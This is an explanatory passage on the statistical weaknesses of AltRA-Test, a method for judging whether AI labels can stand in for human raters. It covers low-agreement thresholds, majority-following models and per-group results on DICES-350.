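### How random answers can pass

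The allowed loss grows as human agreement falls. Omar and colleagues designed the test this way so that it would work for subjective tasks too, but an AI that answers at random also does less damage when people agree less.

Three labels form three pairs, and replacing one label with the AI's changes two of them. If the AI chooses labels at random in the same overall proportions as people do, those two pairs agree only by chance and contribute nothing to alpha. Alpha therefore falls to about a third of its original value.

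| Human agreement (alpha) | Loss from random answers | Allowed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The two quantities are equal at an agreement of about 0.13. Below that, random answers fall within the limit, although they may still fail the test because the estimates are uncertain. In the researchers' simulations, random answers never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2. They passed in 6% to 12% of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

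A related weakness of the original test is that the same AI passes more easily against less reliable raters, as Calderon and colleagues show in simulations. They note that inconsistent raters can also make it harder for an AI to pass, because noise hides the difference between the AI and the rater left out. When agreement is low, they advise using a margin of at most 10 points and labeling more items.

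The threshold matters for chatbot training because raters' agreement was below 0.2 in most of the datasets of preferences between AI outputs that Omar and colleagues tested. Agreement this low can come from firm but opposite views as well as from careless answers.

### Shared judgment and minority views

AltRA-Test measures whether an AI preserves the judgment that raters share, so an AI that suppresses disagreement can improve the result. Suppose people split 60/40 on each item. Replacing one of three people with an AI that always gives the majority's answer raises average pairwise agreement from 52% to about 57%. In the real data, agreement rose in 49 of the 71 cases where a model passed.

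Passing the test also supports replacing only one label in three. If the same AI supplied all three, they would usually be identical, and agreement would be almost perfect even where people would have disagreed.

In simulations with two groups of raters who held different views, an AI that followed the larger group usually passed. An AI that followed a heavily outnumbered group rarely passed, even if it made fewer errors than the human raters. Omar and colleagues offer two variants of the test for researchers who want to preserve such differences. In one, an AI also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin, but this variant needs far more data. With 300 items, an AI exactly as noisy as the raters passed it only 52% of the time.

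The other variant runs the test separately within each group. On DICES-350, four models passed with all raters pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three narrowly failed among Latine raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups.

Latine raters had the highest agreement of any group (0.25), which makes the allowed loss smaller. The analysis used all 123 original raters, including 19 whom the dataset's creators had removed for poor work. None of those 19 were Latine, so the models' failures with this group may partly reflect more careful labeling, not only an outlook that the models missed. In eight of the 13 groups, agreement was below the recommended 0.2, so a pass there is weak evidence that a model represents the group.
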